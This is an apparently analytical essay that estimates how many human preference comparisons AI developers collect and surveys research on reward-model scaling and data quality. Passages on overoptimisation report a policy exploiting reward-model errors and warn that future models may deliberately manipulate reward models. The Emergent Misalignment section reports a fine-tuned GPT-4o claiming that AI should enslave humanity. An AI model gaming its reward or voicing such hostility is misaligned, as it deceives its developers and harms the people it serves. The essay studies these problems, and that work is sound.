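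If a laboratory really spent $1 billion a year, all of it on comparisons at $5 to $10 each, it would get 100 to 200 million of them a year. The true number is probably far lower, because much of the market is now for other kinds of work. Fast Company Middle East describes experts, from physicists to art critics, who produce sample problems, solutions and grading rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking answers to a particular task. Mercor hires consultants, lawyers, bankers and doctors to write rubrics and tests of models' reasoning.

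Such work is expensive per item. Mercor says it spent more than $500,000 on 200 professional tasks for a public benchmark, or over $2,500 each. One task is to diagnose a six-year-old patient from nine pieces of evidence, and another is to value part of a healthcare company. For the price of one task, a developer could buy 250 to 500 comparisons at the assumed rate. The task may still be worth the price, because a program or another model can apply its rubric to every answer the policy produces during training, whereas a comparison covers only two answers.

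Other spending goes on human judgements that have little to do with chat answers. One Mercor contractor mentioned by Fortune watched videos, transcribed what happened in them and rated the quality of model-generated videos. Lambert says the other main uses of human data today are writing prompts and producing difficult tasks at the limit of what models can do. It isn't unusual for developers to order data from several vendors and compare the results, so they also pay for some material more than once.

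The calculation for a whole laboratory therefore needs one more input:

$$\text{comparisons per year} = \frac{\text{spending on human data} \times \text{share spent on comparisons}}{\text{price of one comparison}}$$

The share spent on comparisons is a guess. At 1% of a billion-dollar budget, $10 million would buy 1 to 2 million comparisons, and at 10%, $100 million would buy 10 to 20 million. Scialom's remark would suggest a much higher share for Meta in 2024, but he was speaking only of the alignment budget, and before the market had moved so far towards expert tasks.

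### Project Lily

Counting workers avoids the problem of price. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) is the most detailed recent account, and draws on instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts from an OpenAI programme of that name. OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors for this work. A reviewer picks a task from a dashboard, reads a ChatGPT user's prompt or conversation, summarises what the user seems to want, and then scores and criticises a set of answers that ChatGPT has generated. Under the guides, answers should be helpful, accurate, natural and "appropriately warm". OpenAI also uses the programme to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human.

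Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, reports that there are four answers. The reviewer scores each from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and must note at least three points on which the answers meet or miss the expected behaviour. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports the same scale and pay of more than $50 an hour. Both outlets relayed Cox's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it. The pay figure comes from a single contractor.

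The number of scored answers follows from the size of the workforce, its hours and its speed:

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 300 | Assumed, from a reported "hundreds" |
| Hours per reviewer per week | 20 | Assumed |
| Tasks per hour | 4 | Assumed |
| Answers per task | 4 | Reported |
| Pairs among four answers | 6 | Calculated |

Three hundred people working 20 hours a week at 4 tasks an hour complete 24,000 tasks. At 6 pairs of answers per task, that gives 144,000 implied comparisons a week. These are implied because the reviewers score each answer separately.

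The true number of comparisons must be lower than 144,000, since two answers with the same score give no preference. If reviewers spread their scores evenly and at random over all seven grades, one pair in seven would tie, leaving about 123,000 comparisons. If they used only three of the grades, as people often do when most answers are decent, a third of the pairs would tie, leaving 96,000. OpenAI might also use fewer pairs. Lambert describes a simple method, used for the public data set UltraFeedback, that pairs the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with one lower-scoring answer chosen at random. That would yield at most one comparison per task, or 24,000 a week.

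Even at 24,000 comparisons a week, the reviewers would match the 162,000 behind Anthropic's 2022 assistant in about seven weeks, and Llama 2's 1.4 million in a little over a year. At 144,000 a week, the first would take just over a week and the second about ten weeks.

Each of the assumed inputs could be wrong by a factor of two or more. "Hundreds" could mean 200 people or 900. Fortune reports that some contractors at Mercor, which pays the Lily reviewers, work 10 hours a week and others work 40 or more. Four tasks an hour allows 15 minutes to read a conversation, summarise the request, score four answers and write comments on them, which seems tight for a long conversation and ample for a one-line question.

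At $50 an hour, 300 people working 20 hours a week would cost $300,000 a week, or $15 million over a 50-week year. This falls within Lambert's range for Llama 3.1, so a large developer could easily afford a programme of this size. The price per comparison depends heavily on how comparisons are counted. Each task costs $12.50 in wages, which is about $2 per comparison if OpenAI uses all six pairs, or $12.50 if it uses one.

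It is unclear how OpenAI uses the scores. It could use them to train a reward model, to choose between two versions of ChatGPT, or to find faults that engineers then fix by other means. Only scores used for training belong in a count of the comparisons that shaped the assistant.

Lily is also unlikely to be OpenAI's only source of human judgements. Its reviewers flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy. Patel (2026), in *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under ‘Project Lily’*, takes this as a sign that separate teams check accuracy. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models, and International Business Times notes that Google has disclosed a similar process.

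### A workforce of more than ten thousand

Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that, according to an internal document, OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. It is unclear from the wording whether that figure refers to a single project or several combined.

If 10,000 people worked as the Lily reviewers do in the case above, they would complete 800,000 tasks a week, with up to 4.8 million implied comparisons. At $50 an hour, their wages would be $10 million a week, or $500 million over 50 weeks. With a vendor's markup like the one Mercor once charged, the total cost would be about $700 million a year.

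A company with a data budget of a billion dollars or more could pay that, but it would have little left for the expert tasks and rubrics that vendors now sell. More likely, many of the ten thousand do other work. Some review other contractors' work, partly to catch those who have had an AI do their rating. Project work is also irregular. Mercor's projects last weeks or months, so multiplying one busy week by 50 would exaggerate the yearly total.

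If one contractor in ten instead scored answers at Lily's pace for the whole year, these 1,000 people would complete 80,000 tasks a week, or 4 million in 50 weeks. That gives between 4 million and 24 million comparisons, depending on how many pairs OpenAI takes from each task. One in ten is purely an assumption. It matters as much here as the share of spending does in the calculation from money, because both represent how much of the human-data business still consists of comparing answers.

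### Ratings from users

Users can produce far more ratings than any paid workforce. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026. If one user in a thousand gave one rating a week, OpenAI would receive 900,000 ratings a week, or about 47 million a year. If the number of users has since grown to 1.2 billion, the same rate would give about 62 million a year. The rate of one in a thousand is an assumption, not based on any published figure. A rate of one in ten thousand would give about 5 or 6 million ratings a year, and one in a hundred would give about 500 million.

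Most of these ratings are not comparisons, because the user sees and rates only one answer. The Bradley–Terry model needs two answers to the same prompt, so developers can't combine a thumbs up for a recipe and a thumbs down for a tax calculation into a comparison without a further assumption. They can train on single ratings in other ways. Lambert mentions Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, an algorithm designed for answers marked simply as good or bad.

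Some user ratings do compare two answers. Lambert gives an example from his own use of ChatGPT in which the two answers were so close in content that OpenAI would have learned little from his choice. If we also assume that a tenth of the ratings are comparisons, there would be between 90,000 and 120,000 comparisons a week, about as many as the Lily reviewers produce in the more generous versions of the case above.

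The users who rate answers are also self-selected, and collecting more ratings doesn't correct for this. If 10% of users were unhappy with an answer and were five times as likely as other users to rate it, about 36% of the ratings would be negative. Collecting a hundred times as many ratings wouldn't bring that figure closer to 10%. The developer could correct it if it knew how much more likely unhappy users are to rate, but this probably varies with the topic, the country and the mood of the conversation.

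Paid raters also work from long instructions. OpenAI can tell a Lily reviewer to mark an answer down for flattery or for an unsourced medical claim. A user who clicks a thumbs up may be pleased with the facts, the tone or the end of a tedious task, and the click doesn't record which. Meta's team had the same problem with its chatbot characters. For a narrow question of style, a few thousand comparisons by instructed raters may well be more useful than a million clicks.

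Anthropic's policy allows it to train on user ratings. *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* permits the company to improve its models with chats if the user has allowed it, and with material the user has explicitly provided, for example through the thumbs up and down button. The policy lists these permissions separately, so clicking the button appears to give permission even if the user has not agreed to general use of their chats. The policy doesn't cover business customers, who have different terms.

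OpenAI's stated policy is broader. As Patel summarises it, the company may use consumers' content to improve its models unless they opt out, and authorised staff and service providers may read some of it for that purpose. This use is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT and off for business and education accounts. Opting out does not affect earlier conversations. OpenAI has trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings at least once, in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

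The companies may do much less than these policies permit. Lambert notes that some applications use choices between answers to train future models, while others use them only to compare models. A company could receive 50 million ratings a year and use none of them to train a reward model.

### The resulting range

The estimates can be put side by side if each covers a year, except for Llama 3.1, where the spending was for one model:

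| Basis | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's estimated spending on Llama 3.1 | $5 to $10 per comparison | 1 to 4 million for the model |
| A data budget of $1 billion | 1% to 10% spent on comparisons, at $5 to $10 each | 1 to 20 million |
| Project Lily | 300 people, 20 hours a week, 4 tasks an hour, 1 to 6 pairs per task | 1.2 to 7.2 million |
| OpenAI's ten thousand contractors | One in ten works as in Project Lily | 4 to 24 million |
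| ChatGPT's users | One rating a week from one user in a thousand | 47 to 62 million ratings, mostly of single answers |

A leading developer in 2026 therefore plausibly collects between 1 million and 25 million comparisons a year from paid raters. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because the higher figures require either a tenth of a very large budget or all six pairs from every task. Much of the overlap between the rows comes from their assumptions, which are all guesses about what is reasonable, so it should add only a little confidence.

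The estimate depends most on the share of human-data work that goes into judging answers. Raising that share from 1% to 10% of a billion-dollar budget multiplies the number of comparisons by ten, and raising it to 100% would give as many as 200 million. Counting six pairs per task instead of one changes the Lily figure by a factor of six, while doubling the price of an ordinary comparison halves the total. Even a rounded published figure for the share of work spent judging answers would narrow the estimate more than an exact price or headcount.

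A billion paid comparisons a year is too high an estimate under almost any reasonable assumptions, because it would cost $5 billion even at the lower of the two prices, several times the budget reported for a whole laboratory. The lower limit of the range is much less certain. If a developer uses its reviewers mainly to test finished models and leaves the training comparisons to AI feedback, the number of human comparisons that shape its assistant could be well under a million, even with the same wage bill and number of contractors.

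## Experiments that vary the amount of feedback

A range of 1 million to 25 million paid comparisons a year is wide, but its importance depends on how quickly a reward model improves with more comparisons. Researchers have measured this by training reward models on different numbers of comparisons and testing them on pairs left out of training.

### How accuracy grows

In 2022, Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to the reward models they had trained on their helpfulness comparisons. It gives the share of new pairs in which the model picks the same answer as the rater:

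$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

Here P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. A reward model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons should therefore be right about 72% of the time.

The value of extra data depends on the base of the logarithm, which the paper doesn't state beside the formula. Elsewhere in the paper, "log" means the natural logarithm, since Bai and colleagues give log 64 as about 4.2. If the formula follows the same convention, doubling the comparisons adds 0.015 × ln 2, or about one percentage point. Doubling the number of parameters adds about half a point, so doubling the comparisons adds roughly as much as making the model 4.4 times larger. In base 10, doubling the comparisons would add less than half a point.

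With natural logarithms, the formula predicts the following for a model with 100 billion parameters:

| Comparisons | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 80,000 | 72% |
| 1 million | 76% |
| 25 million | 81% |
| 13 billion | 90% |

By the formula, going from 1 million to 25 million comparisons adds less than five points. If the formula held at that scale, not knowing how many comparisons a leading developer collects would matter less than the wide range suggests.

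The fit may well not hold for the last three rows, which are extrapolations from roughly 90,000 comparisons at most. When the same researchers trained on comparisons of summaries, they saw quite different curves, with a sharp change in behaviour between models of a few hundred million parameters and models of a few billion. Accuracy also has a ceiling somewhere below 100%, because raters often disagree.

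Meta used much larger amounts of feedback for Llama 2, collecting comparisons in weekly batches that grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the fourteenth. The accuracy of its helpfulness reward models generally rose from batch to batch, and larger models did better on the same data. Meta saw no sign of a plateau. The later batches also came from newer versions of the chatbot, so the amount of data and its freshness increased together.

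Even so, the finished helpfulness model picked the rater's choice in only about 63% of Meta's own test pairs, well below the 72% that Bai and colleagues reached with far fewer comparisons. Much of the difference probably comes from the test, since Meta kept near-ties and Anthropic excluded them. The model matched the raters' choices 81% of the time when they had called one answer "significantly better", but only 55% of the time when they had called it "negligibly better" or were unsure. After more than a million comparisons, the model still did little better than chance on the closest pairs, though some of those may have contained no difference worth learning.

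### When the policy exploits the errors

A reward model that ranks most pairs correctly can still be overoptimised, because training steers the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. To measure the harm, researchers need to know the true quality of more answers than people could practically judge.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense by using a model in place of people. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against a small model's scores and measured how the gold score changed.

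The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score went on climbing. Two simple formulas describe the gold score's path. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain over the starting model is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α sets how fast true quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-N sampling, the gain peaks at α²/4β, when d = α/2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. By a divergence of 16, the gain has fallen to zero. Halving β would double the peak and move it to a divergence of 16. The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers,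 and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues offer two reasons for this pattern, and extra comparisons help with them to different degrees. One is noise. If the learned score is the true score plus independent random error, selecting for high scores partly selects for lucky errors. When both are normally distributed, the real share of the apparent gain is

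$$\frac{\text{variance of the true score}}{\text{variance of the true score} + \text{variance of the error}}$$

When the error variance is a third of the true variance, three-quarters of the apparent gain is real. More comparisons should reduce the error. This kind of noise slows the improvement but never reverses it.

Gao and colleagues instead attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among those the raters compared, the reward model will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Another 100,000 comparisons of ordinary answers would not correct this, because none of them would contain an answer that is too long. The developer needs comparisons of the answers that the policy has started to write. Gao and colleagues estimate that training in k rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, would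 raise the final gold score by βd log k, but they derived this from the formula and did not test it.

They also varied the amount of data, using reward models of 12 million parameters. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but the coefficients didn't follow a neat rule as the data grew. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses that gap with a mathematical analysis of how far a policy should move for a given number of comparisons.

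Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Above that number they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Too little training didn't explain the poor results, because going over the same comparisons four times instead of once left the gold score unchanged, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

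This floor of 2,000 comparisons probably reflects the experiment more than a general minimum. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger models did not get past it with much less data, and noted that other findings inside OpenAI contradicted this result. Their reward models also started with no training on preferences, whereas Anthropic's had already learned from comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Bai and colleagues' formula gives a large model about 66% accuracy after 2,000 human comparisons.

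More recent models seem to need even fewer comparisons. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, trained a small scoring network on the internal representations of Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter chat model. They used it to pick the best of 16 answers to each prompt and had a separate gold reward model grade the picks. The average grade was 0.68 after training on 100 comparisons and 1.43 after 1,000, so the scorer was learning from far fewer comparisons than the supposed minimum. Human labels could raise the number needed, because they contain contradictions and the labels from Gao and colleagues' gold model had none.

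Experiments on human comparisons also show overoptimisation. Bai and colleagues split 140,000 comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one model while tracking its score from the other. The scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the model it was training against gave higher scores than the other. Because the halves came from the same raters by the same procedure, this gap mostly reflects the limited number of comparisons behind each model. A mistake that both models had learned, such as scoring confident prose too highly, would not have shown up in the gap.

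A KL penalty was a weak remedy in Gao and colleagues' setup. It had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given divergence, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. Dropping the reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods. With GPT-4 judging the answers, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted about twice as well as a simple quadratic curve.

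Gao and colleagues found no sign that a more capable policy exploits the reward model faster. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. Both are tiny by 2026 standards, and Gao and colleagues warn that the trends may no longer hold once models can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

### Fifteen million votes

If accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the data, researchers have to multiply the number of comparisons many times to see what more of them can do. Hiring raters for that would be very expensive, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes on StackExchange's public forums to label roughly 15 million pairs. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on each pair once, and measured the Bradley–Terry loss on outside tests during training.

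The effect of extra data depended on the kind of test. On tests with planted flaws, such as an inserted factual error or a polished answer to a different question, the loss of all three models fell steadily as the data increased. Six other tests had known correct answers, in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following precise instructions. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. The middle model improved slightly on two but got worse on some of the more difficult ones, and the smallest improved on none.

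On subjective preference, more data brought no improvement at any model size, and on some tests the loss went up. Wang and colleagues took these judgements from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots; from the trained annotators behind HelpSteer2; and from GPT-4, following written guidelines. This is the paper's most important result on how finely comparisons can shape an assistant, because developers can check a sum with a program but rely almost entirely on preferences to learn which tone or level of detail people like.

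Wang and colleagues suspected that style was hiding their models' progress. People and AI judges often favour long, heavily formatted answers, and the models gradually learned not to. Early in training, the model picked the winning answer in 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of those where the shorter one had. The second figure then rose while the first stayed about the same. On a test whose judges liked length, that change would lower the model's score.

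To check this, the team combined each model's score gap with the differences in length, lists, headings and bold type, and chose the weights that best predicted the judges' choices. Accounting for style considerably changed the loss on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 tests, and the change grew as training continued, as it should if the explanation is right. The largest model now beat the middle one on Chatbot Arena.

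But the loss still did not fall as the data grew. HelpSteer2 fits the style explanation worst, because allowing for style made almost no difference there and the loss still did not fall with more data. Overconfidence is not a good explanation either, since choosing new weights also rescales the model's scores. Wang and colleagues leave the lack of improvement as an open question.

One possible answer is that the voters and the judges want different things. Fifteen million votes show very precisely what StackExchange users like in answers that people wrote, mostly to technical questions. If visitors to Chatbot Arena like something else, more StackExchange votes will not reveal it. Another experiment in the paper, in which WorldPM chose the best of 256 answers and AI judges assessed the choices, fits this explanation. When the judge was told to value conciseness, results improved until about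 10 million pairs. When the judge was told only to pick the best output from a human perspective, the largest model did best after about 600,000 pairs.

At around 12.6 million pairs, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model suddenly dropped. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and interpret it as the discovery of a more general representation of preferences. It happened in a single run, so it is weak evidence that 50 or 100 million pairs would produce similar drops.

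The forum votes did help with subjective preference when ordinary comparisons followed them. A 72-billion-parameter model trained only on the roughly 7,000 comparisons in HelpSteer2 predicted the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors 64.8% of the time. Training on the forum votes first raised this to 66.7%. The model seems to have learned from the votes what generally makes an answer good, and then adjusted, through HelpSteer2, to the people whose choices it had to predict.

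### Volume against quality

The source of the comparisons can matter more than their number. Before settling on StackExchange, Wang and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on 800,000 pairs from a different forum. On a broad set of preference tests, the StackExchange version was right 76.7% of the time, the Quora version 66.1% and the Reddit version 59.5%. The team attributes StackExchange's advantage to its strict moderation. Pairs of answers separated by one or two votes worked about as well as pairs separated by 11 or more.

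The same paper trained models on three existing sets of very different sizes. These are the results for the 72-billion-parameter model without the forum votes, after the correction for style:

| Training set | Pairs | Chatbot Arena choices | Mathematics | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1% | 72.8% | 69.6% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.1% | 79.4% | 60.5% |

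With more than a hundred times as many pairs, the model became much better at recognising correct mathematics, slightly better at predicting people's choices, and considerably worse at recognising harmless answers. The table cannot show the effect of size alone, because the sets also differ in other ways, such as HelpSteer2 coming from trained annotators and UltraFeedback from AI. Training on 7,000 careful human comparisons predicted people's preferences almost as well as training on 100,000 comparisons made by a model. When the model was trained on the forum votes first, the 7,000 gave better predictions than the 100,000 did without that step.

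HelpSteer did less well in *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which used DPO to train assistants on five public sets and tested each on the same 14 benchmarks. With a Llama model as the starting point, HelpSteer raised the average score only from 50.1 to 50.4, while the much larger Tulu 3 set raised it to 54.0. This result is compatible with that of Wang and colleagues, who tested how well a reward model predicts choices. The 14 benchmarks were mostly examinations in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, for which a set about general helpfulness is poor preparation. Many of HelpSteer's pairs also contain two answers of similar quality, so DPO has little difference to learn from.

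Djuhera and colleagues then built a better set, UltraMix, from parts of all five. They kept pairs that had clear prompts and whose labels matched an independent reward model's judgments. In four of the sets, only 70–80% of the labels matched. The rest were not necessarily wrong, since the reward model may have been mistaken, particularly about pairs that people had judged. UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than Tulu 3's set, and it produced higher average scores in all eight models that the team tried. The Llama model's average was 56.0.

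Quality filters produced little of that gain. A first version with 170,000 pairs, chosen for clear prompts and reliable labels, scored just 0.2 points above the Tulu 3 set and did worse at code and at following instructions. Most of the improvement came when the team put back 20,000 pairs covering mathematics, code, reasoning and factual questions, some with less polished prompts. A good set apparently needs to cover the behaviour the developer wants to change, even if that means including less polished prompts.

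The Skywork-Reward-V2 team's 2025 results also favour selection, but suggest that volume still matters. The team reported that an early 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on about 290,000 curated pairs (1.8% of a pool of 16 million), outperformed the best 70-billion-parameter reward models of the time. The team later trained on 26 million pairs and credited the final results to both scale and curation.

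Developers can also get more out of the comparisons they already have. Tao, Du and Li started with 1,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons and made slightly altered copies of the answers' internal representations, without writing new text. An eightfold expansion raised the grade of the chosen answers from 1.43 to 2.20. Adding the same number of newly written pairs, labelled by a reward model, raised a fully retrained model's grade only from 1.49 to 1.93. Reward models gave these grades, so the size of the gain for human readers is uncertain.

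### Small sets that change an assistant

The largest effects of small data sets come from demonstrations. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen example answers, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. People judged its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The model handled longer conversations poorly, so the team added 30 example dialogues, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. They concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it style and format.

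Small sets can also change a model's behavior far more than anyone intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about politics, ethics or artificial intelligence. Yet on a selection of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class.

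The number of distinct examples mattered here too. Given the same total amount of training, models that saw 500 examples repeatedly ended up much less misaligned than models that saw 6,000 different ones. This resembles Gao and colleagues' finding that repeating old comparisons was no substitute for new ones. Here, however, the extra variety strengthened the unwanted change without confining it to code.

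Neither experiment shows what 1,000 or 6,000 comparisons would do, so LIMA is not evidence that 1,000 comparisons are enough to make an assistant. A demonstration trains the model on every word of an answer, while a comparison records only which of two finished answers someone preferred, so there is no fair way to convert a number of demonstrations into a number of comparisons.

The experiments do, however, show that pretraining leaves a network able to write in many different characters, and that modest further training can make one of them dominant. Comparisons act on the same network, and the training needn't use demonstrations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers produced the same broad effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for bad answers in a narrow field. They also found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore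 a misaligned model's behaviour. A small set of comparisons could therefore have a large effect if it happened to favour a character that the network can already write. Whether the developer gets only the change it wanted depends on what else the preferred answers have in common.

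## Theoretical limits on what comparisons can determine

Unlike experiments with particular models, mathematical limits can rule out a training method that gets far more from the same comparisons, if the limits' assumptions hold. The simplest limit comes from counting how much information raters supply.

### How much information a comparison carries

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. A million comparisons therefore carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph.

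Raters' mistakes reduce this. Suppose that two raters agree on 73% of pairs, a fairly typical rate, and that each independently picks the better answer with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73, which makes q about 0.84. One rater's label then carries

$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q) \approx 0.36 \text{ bits}$$

A million such labels carry about 45 kilobytes of information. A leading developer plausibly collects 1 to 25 million paid comparisons a year, which would carry at most about 1.1 megabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, about three million times as much as a million labels carry. Almost everything in the network must therefore come from the rest of its training.

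The figure of 0.36 bits assumes that every pair has a better answer, that either answer is equally likely to be the better one, that all pairs are equally difficult, and that raters err independently. Differences in difficulty would raise the figure a little. If raters were always right about 46% of pairs and guessed on the rest, they would still agree 73% of the time, but a label would carry 0.46 bits on average. Shared errors would lower the figure. For example, two raters who always choose the longer answer agree every time, but their labels carry a full bit about length and perhaps nothing about accuracy.

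An even split between raters can mean that the two answers are equally good or that the raters lacked the time or context to find the difference, as *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out. If most people miss an error deep in a long answer, asking more people with the same few minutes will mostly confirm the tie.

A label also adds little if earlier ones already made it predictable. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) compared ways of choosing which pairs to show raters. Their best method borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, which match players with similar records, and favours pairs whose result should be most informative. It clearly beat random pairing when comparisons were scarce. Better pairing can bring the information from each comparison closer to one bit, which is the most a two-way choice can provide.

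### How many situations the comparisons can settle

Even if the total is large enough, the comparisons have to be about the right things. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of people prefer a brief answer to a detailed one in a particular situation, to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The standard polling formula gives the number of comparisons it needs when opinion is close to evenly divided:

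$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384$$

A million comparisons could therefore settle about 2,600 separate situations, and 25 million could settle about 65,000.

The number of comparisons a developer needs depends heavily on how fine a distinction they want to detect. If 73% of people prefer one answer and the developer only needs to know which one, the majority choice in 11 comparisons will be right 95% of the time. If the true share is 52%, the same confidence takes about 1,700 comparisons. Many preferences about tone or length are slight, so they take far more comparisons to detect than strong ones.

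Rare situations are harder still. If the prompts are a random sample of what users ask, a situation that arises once in 100,000 prompts gets about ten comparisons out of a million. Even if people were evenly divided, ten comparisons would split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. After a 7 to 3 result, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of people who prefer the winning answer runs from about 35% to 93%.

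A developer can get around this by deliberately collecting comparisons for a rare situation, as Anthropic did when it asked workers to provoke harmful replies, but only if someone has thought of that situation.

### What generalisation adds

These calculations are too pessimistic because they treat every situation as a separate poll. If a reward model learns that people dislike invented sources in answers to medical questions, it can apply this to legal questions too. It then has to learn how much each feature of an answer matters, and there may be far fewer features than situations.

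Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out the consequences for a simplified reward model. They assume that the true score of an answer is a weighted sum of d known features, which in practice could be the internal representation that a pretrained model computes just before its last layer. Raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. After n comparisons, the error in the estimated weights is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

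$$C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where C is a constant. The number of situations doesn't appear in the formula. With 4,000 features, the square root of d/n is 0.63 after 10,000 comparisons and 0.063 after a million. The constant is unknown for a real model, so these numbers don't translate into an accuracy, but they do show the rate of improvement. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

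The formula measures error only along the directions in which the compared answers differed. If both answers in every pair were equally polite, no number of comparisons would show how much politeness matters. If a policy's answers then vary in politeness, their scores depend on a weight that the raters never influenced.

Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers and prove that a policy that picks the highest-scoring one falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 points of reward on average, however many comparisons are used to estimate the scores. The usual estimate can overrate an answer that raters hardly ever saw, and the policy may then pick that answer, a problem called overoptimisation.

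A more cautious method avoids this. It keeps every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the comparisons, scores each policy under the set least favourable to it, and chooses the policy with the best score. In the same example, its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In general, the guarantee also depends on how well the comparisons cover the answers the best policy would give. Zhu and colleagues show that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. They see this as a theoretical reason to keep the policy near its starting point, as a KL penalty does, although Gao and colleagues found that the penalty helped little in practice.

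The paper also shows that splitting a ranking into separate pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, still leads to the right weights given enough data, but that fitting the whole ranking at once uses the data more efficiently.

These limits assume that the reward model uses the right features, which the comparisons can't confirm. Two reward models could rank every pair that raters saw in the same way and still differ on a question about mixing two medicines, with one scoring a shorter answer that leaves out the warning above a longer one that includes it. Pretraining usually supplies sensible features, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this, so developers have to test it.

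### A limit on how much answers can improve

Developers care more about how much the assistant's answers improve than about how accurate the scores are. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive a limit on that improvement based on the number of comparisons and how far the policy may move.

Their model reduces training to a problem of choice. There is a large stock of possible answers, whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes each answer suitable with probability p. Raters compare M pairs, and whoever picks the pairs knows neither the qualities nor the prompts to come. The starting policy chooses among suitable answers without knowing their quality, so its average is μ. The trained policy can use the comparisons, but its KL divergence from the starting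 policy may not exceed K. Its average gain over μ is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

with a natural logarithm. The proof consists of two separate arguments, and whichever gives the lower limit applies.

K limits how far the policy can move from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence. The starting policy chooses answers without regard to quality, so their quality follows the same normal distribution as a random draw, with standard deviation σ. Raising the average of that distribution by g requires a KL divergence of at least g²/(2σ²). A policy with a limit of K can therefore raise average quality by at most σ√(2K), even if the quality of every answer is known.

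The other term depends on how many answers the raters have seen. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Since the qualities are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Only compared answers that suit the prompt can help, and there are at most 2pM of them on average. Even a policy that always found the best of these could gain at most σ√(2 log(1+2pM)), because the highest of many draws from a normal distribution rises very slowly as the number of draws grows. The argument doesn't depend on the raters' accuracy, so the limit is the same for perfect and noisy labels.

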